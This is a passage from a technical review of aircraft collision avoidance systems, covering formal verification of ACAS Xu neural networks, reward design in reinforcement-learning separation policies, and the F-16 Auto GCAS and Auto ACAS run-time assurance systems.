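| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Held for 41, timed out for 4 |
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held for all |
| Intruder straight ahead, flying away but slower than the ownship: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held for all |
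| Four properties for specific regions, such as "strong right" for a nearby intruder approaching from the left | 1 each | All held |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed |

The researchers later judged the 35 failures acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so it was the property that needed correcting. The failure in the last row was a real disagreement with the ACAS Xu table. Simulations had also revealed it, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. The successful results aren't quite mathematical proofs, because the solver used rounded arithmetic, and the researchers could limit the rounding errors but not rule out their effect.

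A proven property can also have little to do with safety. In the box above, the network gives the intended advisory, but far too late to help. The aircraft are at most 1,800 ft apart and closing at 1,940 ft/s or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move the ownship only about 20 ft sideways in that time, but avoiding an NMAC at the same altitude takes 500 ft of horizontal separation.

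### Following the network second by second

Researchers must analyse the network together with the aircraft's motion to find out whether the aircraft avoids an NMAC. Julian and Kochenderfer did this for early versions of VCAS and HCAS. They divided the states into small cells and used a solver to find every advisory the network could give in each cell. They then calculated which cells the aircraft could reach one second later and repeated the process. If the set of reachable cells stops changing and never includes an NMAC, the system is safe for all time, provided the aircraft behave as assumed.

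The proof for VCAS, which assumed that the intruder flies level, held even if the ownship's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 ft/s², about a sixth of gravity, but not by 6 ft/s². It failed with a pilot delay of three seconds, because the network could keep reversing its advice while the pilot was still following an earlier advisory. The proof held again when an online penalty was added to prevent a second reversal. The ACAS X team had adopted the same rule after finding repeated reversals in simulation.

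The HCAS proof was much more fragile. It guaranteed a separation of 1,046 ft if the ownship flew at 200 ft/s and turned exactly as advised, while the intruder flew straight at 185 ft/s. Small variations in the turn rates broke it. Julian and Kochenderfer then lowered the penalty for alerting, recomputed the table and retrained the networks. The new networks alerted more often, and the proof held when turn rates varied by 0.2 degrees per second.

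They couldn't prove safety when the two aircraft had equal speeds, or when the measured position could be wrong by 5% of the range. The method overestimates where the aircraft can go, so a failed proof doesn't mean an NMAC would occur. But the HCAS version in the German Aerospace Center's exceptions study sets both speeds to 200 ft/s, so matching its table exactly would not prove a network safe.

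In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the original 45 networks across their full range of speeds. They started from every possible NMAC and worked backwards in one-second steps, looking for a path that began outside the system's range. They rounded the state before giving it to the network so that the number of cases would be finite. They also made the generous assumptions that sensors are perfect, turns are immediate and exact, speeds are constant, and the intruder flies straight.

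Their program found NMACs in less than a minute, and these also occurred when they ran the original networks without rounding. In one case, a fast intruder entered the system's range and the ownship began to turn at once, but was too slow to get clear. The table covers the same range, so it would probably have failed too. In another, the ownship was already moving out of the intruder's path when the network turned it back. In a third, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the NMAC, just as the intruder's bearing passed from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but very different inputs to the network.

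Bak and Tran proved that the version with rounding is safe if the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. That is at least 590 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise and much faster than most drones fly. At 964 ft/s, they again found an NMAC with the original networks.

They also tested how often random simulation would find these failures. On average, 1.5 million encounters produced 17 NMACs when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when their vertical separation was shrinking. Even 150 million encounters with shrinking separation included no failure with an ownship faster than 343 ft/s, although one exists at 964 ft/s. Such cases may be very rare in real traffic, so finding them doesn't mean the networks have a high risk ratio.

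*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) does not try to rule out an NMAC, but proves that its probability is below 0.0605 for the paper's model of the aircraft's motion. This bound, about 1 in 17, is too weak to support certification on its own. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) covers unlimited time without analysing the network and the aircraft's motion together, but its exhaustive analysis of VCAS is for intruders in level flight.

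### Whether the test data cover the right encounters

In August 2026, the German Aerospace Center published a study of the data used to test such networks. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, ask whether the test encounters are representative, meaning that each input has the distribution expected in operation. The method has three steps:

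1. Choose a target distribution for each input, preferably from real flights.
2. Divide the input's range into bins and check that every bin contains data.
3. Measure how far the data differ from the target.

For the third step, they use two measures:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}, \qquad V = \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{(Q_i - P_i)^2}{P_i}}$$

Here $P_i$ is the share of encounters that should fall in bin $i$, and $Q_i$ is the share that does. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is especially sensitive to bins with too little data. $V$, Cramér's V, measures the overall difference. Both are zero for a perfect match. The researchers did not use the more familiar chi-squared test because, with so much data, it rejected even an input that matched its target almost perfectly.

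They applied the method to 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations. An input passes if every bin contains data, $D_{\text{KL}}$ is below 0.15 and $V$ is below 0.20.

| Input | Bins with data | $D_{\text{KL}}$ | $V$ | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS: relative altitude | 90% | 1.04 | 0.17 | No |
| VCAS: ownship vertical rate | 64% | 1.55 | 0.24 | No |
| VCAS: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.001 | Yes |
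| HCAS: distance | 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 | Yes |
| HCAS: bearing | 99% | 1.12 | 0.28 | No |
| HCAS: relative heading | 95% | 1.16 | 0.56 | No |
| HCAS: intruder speed | 100% | 0.04 | 0.02 | Yes |
| HCAS: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.002 | 0.006 | Yes |

Half the inputs fail, but this is weak evidence about the networks because the earlier simulations weren't meant to be representative and the researchers based the targets on expert judgement instead of flight data. The target for relative altitude spreads encounters from 2,800 ft below the ownship to 2,800 ft above it, while most of the data lie within 500 ft. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that real encounters also cluster at small altitude differences, so the target may be wrong.

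The method also checks each input separately, so the data could have the right share of every speed and every bearing and still lack a dangerous combination of them. The researchers cover combinations in separate work. In this study, they fixed the ownship's speed at 865 ft/s, so the data couldn't include the slow ownships involved in most of the NMACs in Bak and Tran's random simulations. The method examines only the inputs, so it would give the same result if every advisory were wrong.

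### What European guidance asks for

The study follows guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU. The published version is Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work with them. EASA asks developers to show that their data are complete and representative and that the trained model is reliable throughout its intended operating conditions. The guidance sets no numerical limits for representativeness, so the 0.15 and 0.20 above are the researchers' own suggestions.

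EASA has since released for consultation a proposed Issue 3, which adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. An EASA (2026) paper for a September conference still describes it as proposed. EASA has separately proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026.

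Guidance of this kind is used to check a system against its requirements. Christensen and colleagues treat the table as the "ground truth", so the main requirement for their networks is to agree with it. If the table's designers had set the penalty for alerts ten times too high, the table would advise turns too late, and a network that reproduced the delay exactly would still meet that requirement.

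None of the checks tests whether the original penalties were right. An analysis of the aircraft's motion may fail to prove that a policy is safe, as it did for HCAS once turn rates varied, and the designers can respond by lowering the penalty for alerts. But the analysis doesn't count unnecessary alerts, so it can't determine how low that penalty should be. It also can't reveal a hazard that the penalties leave out, such as terrain in HCAS.

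## Avoidance policies trained by reinforcement learning

The ACAS Xu networks learned from a finished table, so their designers could check every output against it. Reinforcement learning needs no table, because the neural network learns by controlling an aircraft in a simulator. It receives a reward or penalty after each step and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Researchers mostly try this where a table would be too large, such as in dense traffic or when the system has to combine turns with climbs. The developers of ACAS X are wary of it. In their 2025 review, Katz and colleagues call such techniques "often brittle" and say they need careful tuning to make the resulting logic safe.

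### Learning from flights instead of solving for a table

Value iteration updates every state in the table, including states an aircraft would almost never reach, and gives the same answer every time. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates its estimates only from states that its simulated flights pass through, and it uses one outcome at a time instead of the probabilities of all possible outcomes.

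Cone, Owen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System*, used a common method called deep Q-learning. The network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each simulated step, the algorithm moves this estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ is the state that followed. Suppose the network values a right turn at 0.40, the step costs 0.001, and the best action in the next state has a value of 0.45. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is about 0.44, so the algorithm raises its estimate for the turn slightly. This is the Bellman equation with one sampled outcome in place of the average over all outcomes.

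Another method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), adjusts the probability of each action directly. It makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and it limits how far the policy can change in one update.

The network that Cone and colleagues trained takes 25 inputs and chooses among nine combinations of turning and climbing. ACAS X uses separate tables for turning and climbing. The network handles them together, but its designer has no assurance that the policy is the best one for its rewards, even within the simulator.

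### How much delay a loss of separation is worth

The 2025 diffusion study by Li and colleagues lists the rewards for its experiments:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Arrival at the waypoint | +1 |
| Each time step | −0.001 |
| Loss of separation (under 10 km) | −0.5 |
| NMAC (under 200 m), which ends the flight | −1 |
| Timeout after 1,000 steps | About −0.5 |

Dividing by the step penalty turns these into delays. One loss of separation costs as much as 500 steps, and one NMAC as much as 1,000. A timeout carries about the same penalty as a loss of separation, but by then the flight has also lost 1 in step penalties. Some complete flights show how the terms add up:

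| Flight | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Arrives after 300 steps | 0.70 |
| Arrives after 300 steps, with one loss of separation | 0.20 |
| Arrives after 800 steps | 0.20 |
| Times out | −1.50 |
| Loses separation, then has an NMAC after 150 steps | −1.65 |

A near mid-air collision (NMAC) incurs only a slightly larger total penalty than flying around until the time limit. A shortcut that saves 100 steps would justify an added NMAC risk of about 4% under the break-even rule.

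The algorithm also discounts by 0.99 per step, which changes these rates. An endless series of step penalties adds up to only 0.001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.1, so step penalties alone cannot outweigh the penalty for an immediate loss of separation. Delay still matters because it postpones the reward for arriving. An aircraft that is about to arrive should accept up to 60 steps of delay to avoid losing separation. If it is more than about 79 steps from its waypoint, it should accept any delay, even if it never arrives. The timeout penalty does little to discourage such long delays, because 1,000 steps ahead its discounted value is only 0.00002.

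But the scores that Li and colleagues report don't fit this list. In light traffic, every flight with their diffusion policy arrived, after 258 steps on average, which should give an average score of about +0.74. The reported average is about −96. The paper's formal objective also penalizes squared distance from the waypoint at every step, and a total penalty of about 0.38 per step would explain the gap. If training used that distance penalty and left the others unchanged, the penalty for a loss of separation was little more than the average penalty for one step of delay, and the penalty for an NMAC was less than that for three steps.

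An NMAC also ends the flight, which stops the distance penalty. Under this version of the reward, an aircraft at the start of its flight would score higher by colliding at once than by arriving safely. The diffusion policy didn't learn to do that, perhaps because aircraft seldom enter the 200 m zone around an intruder during random exploration. But the short list of rewards is probably not the objective used in training, so the 500-step exchange rate may never have applied there.

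### What the diffusion policy achieved

The simulated airspace is a 400 km square with three flight levels and 12 crossing routes. Intruders fly straight at 800 km/h and never react. The controlled aircraft detects only the three nearest intruders. At each step, it can change its heading by 5 degrees, its speed by 50 knots and its altitude by one flight level, in any combination.

A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and removes noise from them in ten steps to produce a score for each of the 27 combinations. Training steers this process towards manoeuvres with high estimated value. Li and colleagues wanted the policy to keep several good manoeuvres available, because ordinary policies tend to settle on one and may have no alternative if something blocks it.

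Training also used a curriculum of 12 stages, in which the number of intruders rose from 3 to 36 and the distance that counted as a loss of separation grew from 4.5 to 10 km. The policy moved up a stage once it succeeded in at least 90 of its last 100 flights.

Li and colleagues compared it with other learning algorithms, including PPO, TD3 and two versions of deep Q-learning (Rainbow-DQN and Safe-DQN-X). They ran each for 1,000 test flights at each of three traffic levels. The heaviest level had 48 intruders, more than in training.

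| Algorithm, 48 intruders | Arrived | Lost separation | NMAC | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 94.1% | 2.8% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| PPO | 93.3% | 10.7% | 6.4% | 0.3% |
| Safe-DQN-X | 91.2% | 7.2% | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| Rainbow-DQN | 90.3% | 11.3% | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| TD3 | 4.3% | 27.1% | 8.0% | 87.7% |

The diffusion policy and PPO failed to arrive about equally often, but nearly all of PPO's failures were NMACs, while most of the diffusion policy's were timeouts. That difference matters greatly for safety, but the published rewards barely reflect it. Assuming each NMAC happened halfway through a flight, the diffusion policy would earn about 0.56 per flight and PPO about 0.51, a difference equivalent to about 50 steps of delay. PPO even finished training with slightly more reward than the diffusion policy.

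In tests that removed parts of the system, a policy whose distribution over manoeuvres was limited to a single peak had NMACs in 6.4% of flights, the same as PPO, and training without the curriculum gave 2.9%. The researchers also chose how strongly the value estimates should concentrate the policy on the best manoeuvres. One setting gave 0.88% NMACs and 90.9% arrivals, but they preferred one that gave 1.20% and 94.1%. The balance between safety and efficiency therefore depends on this setting as well as on the reward.

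The reported NMAC rates may be too low for all five algorithms. The paper gives a time step of about 30 seconds, in which two aircraft flying head-on at 800 km/h each get more than 13 km closer. If the simulator checks distances only at the end of each step, it would miss most head-on passes within 200 m. The actual step was probably shorter, because a flight of 258 30-second steps would last over two hours, and the airspace takes half an hour to cross. Even with 5-second steps, the aircraft would get about 2 km closer between checks.

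### Separation by speed control alone

Aziz and Wei (2026), in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, trained a policy for air taxis that stay on their routes and only change speed, by 5 knots at a time. They can slow to a hover. The reward depends on which of three situations the aircraft is in:

- **No loss of separation predicted:** it earns more the closer it is to its desired speed.
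- **Loss of separation predicted or under way:** it pays a penalty that grows as the breach approaches, and a further one for proximity once the aircraft are within 5 nautical miles.
- **NMAC, within 500 ft:** it pays 100, and the simulator removes it.

The reward function switches between the speed reward and the conflict penalty instead of adding them. During a predicted conflict, an aircraft gets no speed reward that could offset the penalty in the same second.

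Aziz and Wei publish only the NMAC weight, but their results imply a minimum value for the speed reward. The best network's discounted return reached about 83. With a discount factor of 0.99 per second, the speed reward can total at most 100 times its maximum per second, so that maximum must be at least 0.83. Before discounting, the NMAC penalty therefore equals at most the speed reward from two minutes of flying at exactly the desired speed. The aircraft also loses any reward it would have received later, so an NMAC reduces its return by more than the penalty alone.

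The policy is a transformer, a network that processes each intruder as a separate item, so it can handle any number of them. Aziz and Wei trained one-, two- and three-layer versions three times each and compared them with an earlier design that uses attention alone. They trained the networks on two routes that crossed at random angles. They also tested them on layouts the networks hadn't seen, including three merging routes followed by a four-way intersection.

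| Layout and most aircraft present at once | Attention alone | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training layout, up to 5 | 0.008 | 0 | 0 | 0.011 |
| Training layout, 6–10 | 0.080 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.049 |
| Training layout, 11 or more | 0.337 | 0 | 0 | 0.091 |
| Merge and intersection, up to 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Merge and intersection, 6–10 | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0.019 |
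| Merge and intersection, 11 or more | 0.023 | 0 | 0 | 0.177 |

The figures are mean NMACs per simulated episode. The one-layer and two-layer networks performed very well at every density, including on the new layout, but they did worse on loss of separation. With the one-layer network, the time that pairs of aircraft spent too close averaged 678 seconds per episode across all layouts, and 1,569 seconds on randomly generated routes. On those routes, the simulator could remove an aircraft that had lost separation and was able to stop, which would have prevented some NMACs that a real system would still have to handle.

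### Two earlier experiments

In 2019, researchers used learning to repair a table instead of replacing it. Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, solved for a table that handles one intruder, and combined several intruders by keeping the worst value, as ACAS X does. They then trained a network to supply a correction $\delta$:

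$$Q(s,a) \approx (1 - w_c)\,Q_{\text{table}}(s,a) + w_c\,\delta(s,a)$$

The weight on the correction is $w_c$. The better of two versions takes the four nearest intruders and the destination as inputs, neither of which the pairwise table can represent. Its reward penalises proximity, NMACs, alerts, sharp turns and flying away from the destination. It averages the proximity and NMAC penalties over the intruders, so an NMAC with one of four intruders incurs a quarter of the penalty for an NMAC with all four.

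| Take-offs per km² per hour | No system | Table | Table with correction | Route length, table | Route length, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.1 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 30.2 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 40 | 57.6 | 8.2 | 5.1 | 3.09 | 1.44 |
| 60 | 85.5 | 92.3 | 17.4 | 7.69 | 1.62 |

The first three columns of results are NMACs (within 150 m) per 1,000 flight hours, and route length is relative to a straight line. In the densest traffic, the table did not lower the NMAC rate compared with having no system. Each turn away from one aircraft led towards others, and routes became almost eight times as long. Because flights took longer, an average flight had about eight times as many NMACs as with no system. The correction removed most of this effect by alerting less readily and taking the destination into account.

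Cone and colleagues suspected that an earlier learned policy had performed worse than ACAS Xu because of its reward weights. They fixed the NMAC penalty at 1 and searched for values for three others: one for each step with an alert, one for reversing an advisory, and one for ending an alert. The penalty for ending an alert discourages the network from cancelling an advisory to avoid the reversal penalty, which the early ACAS X costs allowed.

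Testing one set of weights meant training three networks for six hours and running each through 50,000 encounters. The search therefore used a surrogate model, a quick-to-compute statistical estimate of how the results depend on the weights, to choose which set to try next. The search ran for 147 iterations.

Cone and colleagues used a separate score for the search. They divided each policy's result on each measure by that of ACAS Xu and squared the ratio, so that doing much worse on one measure would count heavily. They weighted alerts at 0.80, reversals at 0.15 and NMACs at only 0.05, because many of the networks avoided NMACs by alerting in almost every encounter. They kept adjusting these weights as they saw which policies the search favoured.

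| | Untuned | Tuned | ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty per step with an alert | 0.01 | 0.0007 | – |
| Penalty for a reversal | 0.05 | 0.087 | – |
| Penalty for ending an alert | 0.05 | 0.013 | – |
| NMACs per 1,000 encounters | 6.2 | 2.4 | 0.98 |
| Encounters with an alert | 16.0% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Encounters with a reversal | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The largest change was to the alert penalty. At the untuned weight, a 20-step alert incurred a penalty of 0.2, not counting the penalty for ending it, so it was worth issuing only if it reduced the NMAC risk by more than 20 percentage points. The tuned weight lowered this threshold to 1.4 points. The tuned network had 61% fewer NMACs than the untuned one, but still more than twice as many as ACAS Xu, and it alerted slightly more often.

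### Where training goes wrong

**NMACs are rare in the training data.** Li and colleagues keep the last million steps in memory and draw 128 of them at random for each update. If those steps came from flights like the ones in their medium-density test, where 0.3% ended in an NMAC, the memory would hold about 11 NMACs, and only about one update in 700 would include one. The network would mostly learn to fly to a waypoint and would learn very little about NMACs, the most important event.

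Cone and colleagues trained their networks on generated encounters, about 40% of which would end in a near mid-air collision if the ownship did nothing. The natural rate in their test encounters is about 1%. This difference wouldn't matter for a policy stored as a table, because the best action in a state doesn't depend on how often the state occurs. But a network can't fit every state equally well, so it fits the common ones best. The researchers suspect the inflated rate made many of their networks overcautious.

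**Frequent small penalties can outweigh a rare large one.** *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Sharifi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets a penalty of 1 for an NMAC within 100 m, ten times the reward for a delivery. A drone also receives a penalty for every three-second step it spends within 500 m of an intruder. At 300 m this penalty is 0.05, so following another drone at that distance for one minute adds up to the same penalty as an NMAC.

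Aziz and Wei suggest two reasons why their three-layer network had more NMACs. It may have needed more training because it was larger, or it may have over-optimised the frequent speed reward. The first explanation fits the results better. The network kept closest to the desired speeds, but it also earned the lowest total reward of the three, which is hard to reconcile with successful exploitation of the speed reward.

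**The random seed can change the policy.** The seed sets a network's starting values and the order of its training data. Cone and colleagues trained three networks with the same penalties but different seeds, and the networks issued alerts in 19%, 32% and 92% of encounters. The search for penalty weights wrongly treated this wide spread as a reason to explore similar settings further, and the researchers had to choose some of the weights by hand. They eventually rejected unstable settings, but alert rates under the setting they selected still ranged from 19% to 27%.

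**Other learning aircraft change the problem.** Sharifi and colleagues simulated two companies' fleets, each with ten delivery drones, on merging and crossing routes over a Dallas suburb. A learning fleet faced either another learning fleet or one that followed fixed rules. The second fleet's drones were slower and had shorter-range sensors.

| Fleets | NMACs per episode | Average reward (thousandths) |
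|---|---|---|
| Both follow rules | 0.77 | −3.15 |
| Both learn | 0.22 | −1.41 |
| One learns, one follows rules | 0.006 | −1.76 |

Two learning fleets earned more reward than the mixed pair but had over 30 times as many NMACs. If the averages are per drone and per step, the extra NMACs lowered the reward by only about 0.0001, and smoother, more efficient flying easily offset this loss. When both fleets had the stronger drones, the ratio of NMACs fell to about two to one, but the pair with the higher reward was again less safe.

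A learning fleet's experience goes out of date as the other fleet's policy changes, whereas a rule-based fleet's policy stays the same throughout training. That may explain the difference in NMACs, but the rule-based drones also adjusted their speed more than necessary, which could have kept them further from other aircraft. Either way, a policy's NMAC rate applies only to the mix of traffic in which it was measured, so a company that updates its software could change the risk for a competitor whose software hasn't changed.

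### How brittle are the newer policies?

The 2022 results support Katz and colleagues, as does the failure of TD3 in 2025. Even after tuning, TD3 reached its waypoint in fewer than 6% of flights at every density. The best recent policies are sturdier. The diffusion policy's NMAC rate rose from 0.3% to 1.2% when traffic exceeded the training density, a real but limited loss of safety. Li and colleagues trained five times at each setting they tested, and the average success rate at their chosen settings stayed at about 94%. The one-layer transformer coped with layouts it had never seen. The training process is now more brittle than the best policies it produces, at least while those policies receive accurate inputs.

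*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) tests how satellite navigation errors affect a PPO policy that controls the speed of small drones. With good satellite navigation, the policy has almost no near mid-air collisions (NMACs), which the study defines as passes within 100 m. Zongo and Wei added errors of up to 60 m in each horizontal coordinate and 2 m/s in speed, chosen to make intruders look further away and less threatening than they were. Errors of this size can easily make an NMAC look like a safe pass.

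Two safety filters that need no retraining were compared. Both estimate the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the assumed error. The first checks whether the policy's chosen action meets a safety condition in that situation and replaces the action if it doesn't, which made almost no difference. The second gives the dangerous situation to the policy as its input and accepts whatever action the policy chooses, which reduced near mid-air collisions (NMACs) by 90%.

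The first filter probably had too little influence on the separation. It looks one second ahead and chooses among three speed changes, and a change of 2.6 m/s alters the separation by less than 3 m in that time. The policy had learned to slow down much earlier. The successful filter offers no guarantee, because it depends on the policy responding well to the corrected input and on real errors staying within the assumed limit.

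Each study provides some evidence beyond average results in ordinary simulated traffic:

| Study | Further evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer, 2019 | Stress tests with aircraft converging on one area | The correction can override the table |
| Cone and colleagues, 2022 | Direct comparison with ACAS Xu | The final test reused the encounters from the tuning |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | Heavier traffic than in training; tests with parts removed | Intruders never react |
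| Aziz and Wei, 2026 | Unseen layouts | Results pool the three training runs, which could hide a bad one |
| Sharifi and colleagues, 2026 | Five training runs; NMACs broken down by fleet and location | Only one route network |
| Zongo and Wei, 2026 | Worst-case navigation errors within a limit | No proof that the filtered policy is safe |

This is far less evidence than ACAS X needed. A policy with no NMACs in 1,000 flights, like the diffusion policy in light traffic, could still have a true rate of 3 in 1,000. Adaptive stress testing could search these policies for likely failures. Solvers like the one used on the ACAS Xu networks could check the policies' advice over whole regions of states, but without a table to compare it with, the designers would have to specify the right advice themselves.

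In the only direct comparison with an ACAS X table, from 2022, the table outperformed the learned policy. The newer studies mostly compare learned policies with one another or with simple rules, so they don't show that learning would do better than the table in the encounters ACAS X handles. Their rewards also leave out terrain, which *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses separately for a jet trainer.

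## Automatic ground collision avoidance on fighter jets

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014, takes control from the pilot only when the jet is about to hit the ground. A terrain penalty, by contrast, affects every choice a planner makes. Auto GCAS has no reward for reaching a goal, and according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), it uses no machine learning.

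Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. A simple monitor checks the commands from a pilot or a complex controller and changes them only when they would be unsafe. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) write in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the monitor should keep the aircraft within its safety limits while staying as close as possible to the original command. Engineers can then verify the monitor without having to verify the pilot or controller.

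### Acting at the last moment

Auto GCAS predicts the jet's path from its GPS position and altitude, and compares that path with an onboard terrain map. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, if a crash is likely, the system first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot doesn't, it rolls the jet upright, pulls into a 5 g climb, and returns control once the jet is on a safe path.

To act as late as possible, the system has to know how much height the recovery itself will use. A simplified version of the test is

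$$\min_t \big[ z_{\text{recovery}}(t) - z_{\text{terrain}}(t) \big] \le \text{buffer}$$

where $z_{\text{recovery}}(t)$ is the jet's height $t$ seconds into a recovery that starts now, and $z_{\text{terrain}}(t)$ is the height of the ground below it. The buffer covers errors in the map, the navigation and the predicted path. As long as the recovery path clears the terrain by more than the buffer, the pilot still has time and the system does nothing.

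The height used depends mainly on speed and dive angle. For a jet with its wings level at constant speed $V$, diving at angle $\gamma$ and pulling $n$ times the force of gravity, it is

$$\Delta H = \frac{V^2}{g} \ln \frac{n - \cos\gamma}{n - 1}$$

At 450 knots and 5 g, this gives:

| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Height lost in each second before it |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 70 ft | 130 ft |
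| 30° | 590 ft | 380 ft |
| 60° | 2,110 ft | 660 ft |

No fixed minimum altitude could suit all three dives. A limit of 3,000 ft would interrupt nearly all low flying, while a limit of 300 ft would trigger far too late in a steep dive. On a test flight in 2017, Auto GCAS correctly stayed inactive as a jet crossed a ridge at 250 ft and about 450 knots. In May 2016, it took over at roughly 8,000 to 9,000 ft from a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. The jet had dropped about 9,000 ft in less than ten seconds, and it fell roughly another 4,000 ft before it recovered.

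### Why preventing collisions comes third

Shapiro lists three requirements for Auto GCAS, in order of priority:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft lose controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** It must let the pilot fly low, attack ground targets, manoeuvre in combat and fly in close formation.
3. **Prevent collisions.** It must manoeuvre automatically to avoid hitting the ground.

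*Automatic Aircraft Collision Avoidance Algorithm Design for Fighter Aircraft* (Turner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2012) explains that a related system also puts preventing collisions last among its priorities, because partial protection that pilots accept is better than full protection that they reject. If the risk is the same on every flight, a system that prevents 98% of ground collisions and is always on prevents more of them than a perfect system that pilots switch off on one flight in twenty.

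*Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) uses "nuisance" to mean an intervention that is unnecessary, badly timed or disruptive. ACAS X discourages nuisances with a penalty for alerting, which it weighs against the risk of a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Auto GCAS should instead avoid them by waiting until after a pilot would have acted. An attentive pilot should then never notice the system, but the delay leaves little margin if the predicted recovery path is wrong.

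### The record

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because it is older. The higher count was still current in December 2026, when the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division announced that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Aviation Week reports that the US Navy also plans to install it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

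These saves are stronger evidence than any simulation in which an aircraft avoids a hill, because real pilots were seconds from death. But calculating a success rate also requires the number of equipped jets that hit the ground anyway. According to Shapiro, the programme stalled in the 1990s, and when the Air Force physician Pete Mapes reviewed it in 2003, the accident study he received also lacked the figures needed to calculate rates. Mapes added flying hours and found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated.

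AFRL states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. These crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The 98% figure is a claim about the system's capability, which 12 saves can't confirm.

In 103 test flights, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If these were independent and typical of real emergencies, the true failure rate would probably be below about 1 in 560. But the tests were planned, so they are weaker evidence of how the system would handle a fault in the map or a dive nobody thought to try.

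### Adding the other aircraft

The companion system for avoiding mid-air collisions, Auto ACAS, does use a score. In the 2012 design by Turner and colleagues, each jet has nine possible manoeuvres. Seven roll the jet by up to 90 degrees either way and pull 5 g, one pushes the nose down at −0.5 g, and one continues whatever the pilot was doing. Each jet predicts its path for three of these over the next 4.5 seconds and shares the results by datalink. Every jet then scores all the combinations (81 for four jets) by the predicted miss distances between aircraft, with an allowance for uncertainty, and picks the best one.

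The system uses the score to choose which way each jet turns. To decide when to turn, it surrounds each jet's best escape path with a cone that covers the uncertainty in the jet's position, and it acts when two cones touch. If the cones already overlap, it does nothing, because the jets might have chosen incompatible manoeuvres and the system puts doing no harm ahead of a last attempt to avoid the collision.

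Training rules keep fighters at least 500 ft apart, so Auto ACAS has to wait until its own manoeuvre would leave less than 500 ft between them. A successful manoeuvre could therefore meet the ACAS X definition of an NMAC, and tests of Auto ACAS that used this definition would record it as a failure.

The 2012 score covers only distances between aircraft, not height above the ground. A nose-down push is reasonable at 20,000 ft, but three seconds of it from level flight lowers a jet by about 220 ft and leaves it descending at about 145 ft per second. Auto GCAS would have to reverse the same push at 300 ft above the ground. Turner and colleagues left the integration of the two systems for later.

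The Air Force has since tested a combined version, Auto ICAS, on the F-16. Norris (2017) flew in one of the test jets and reported on it for Aviation Week, in an article that a blog republished as *acas for jagerfly veldig informativt*. The hardest test sent two F-16s head-on through a gap between two mountains. They flew at altitudes 1,200 ft apart for safety, but the software treated their altitudes as equal. Both jets banked right and pulled into a 5 g climbing turn, and Norris's jet passed between the other aircraft and the peak.

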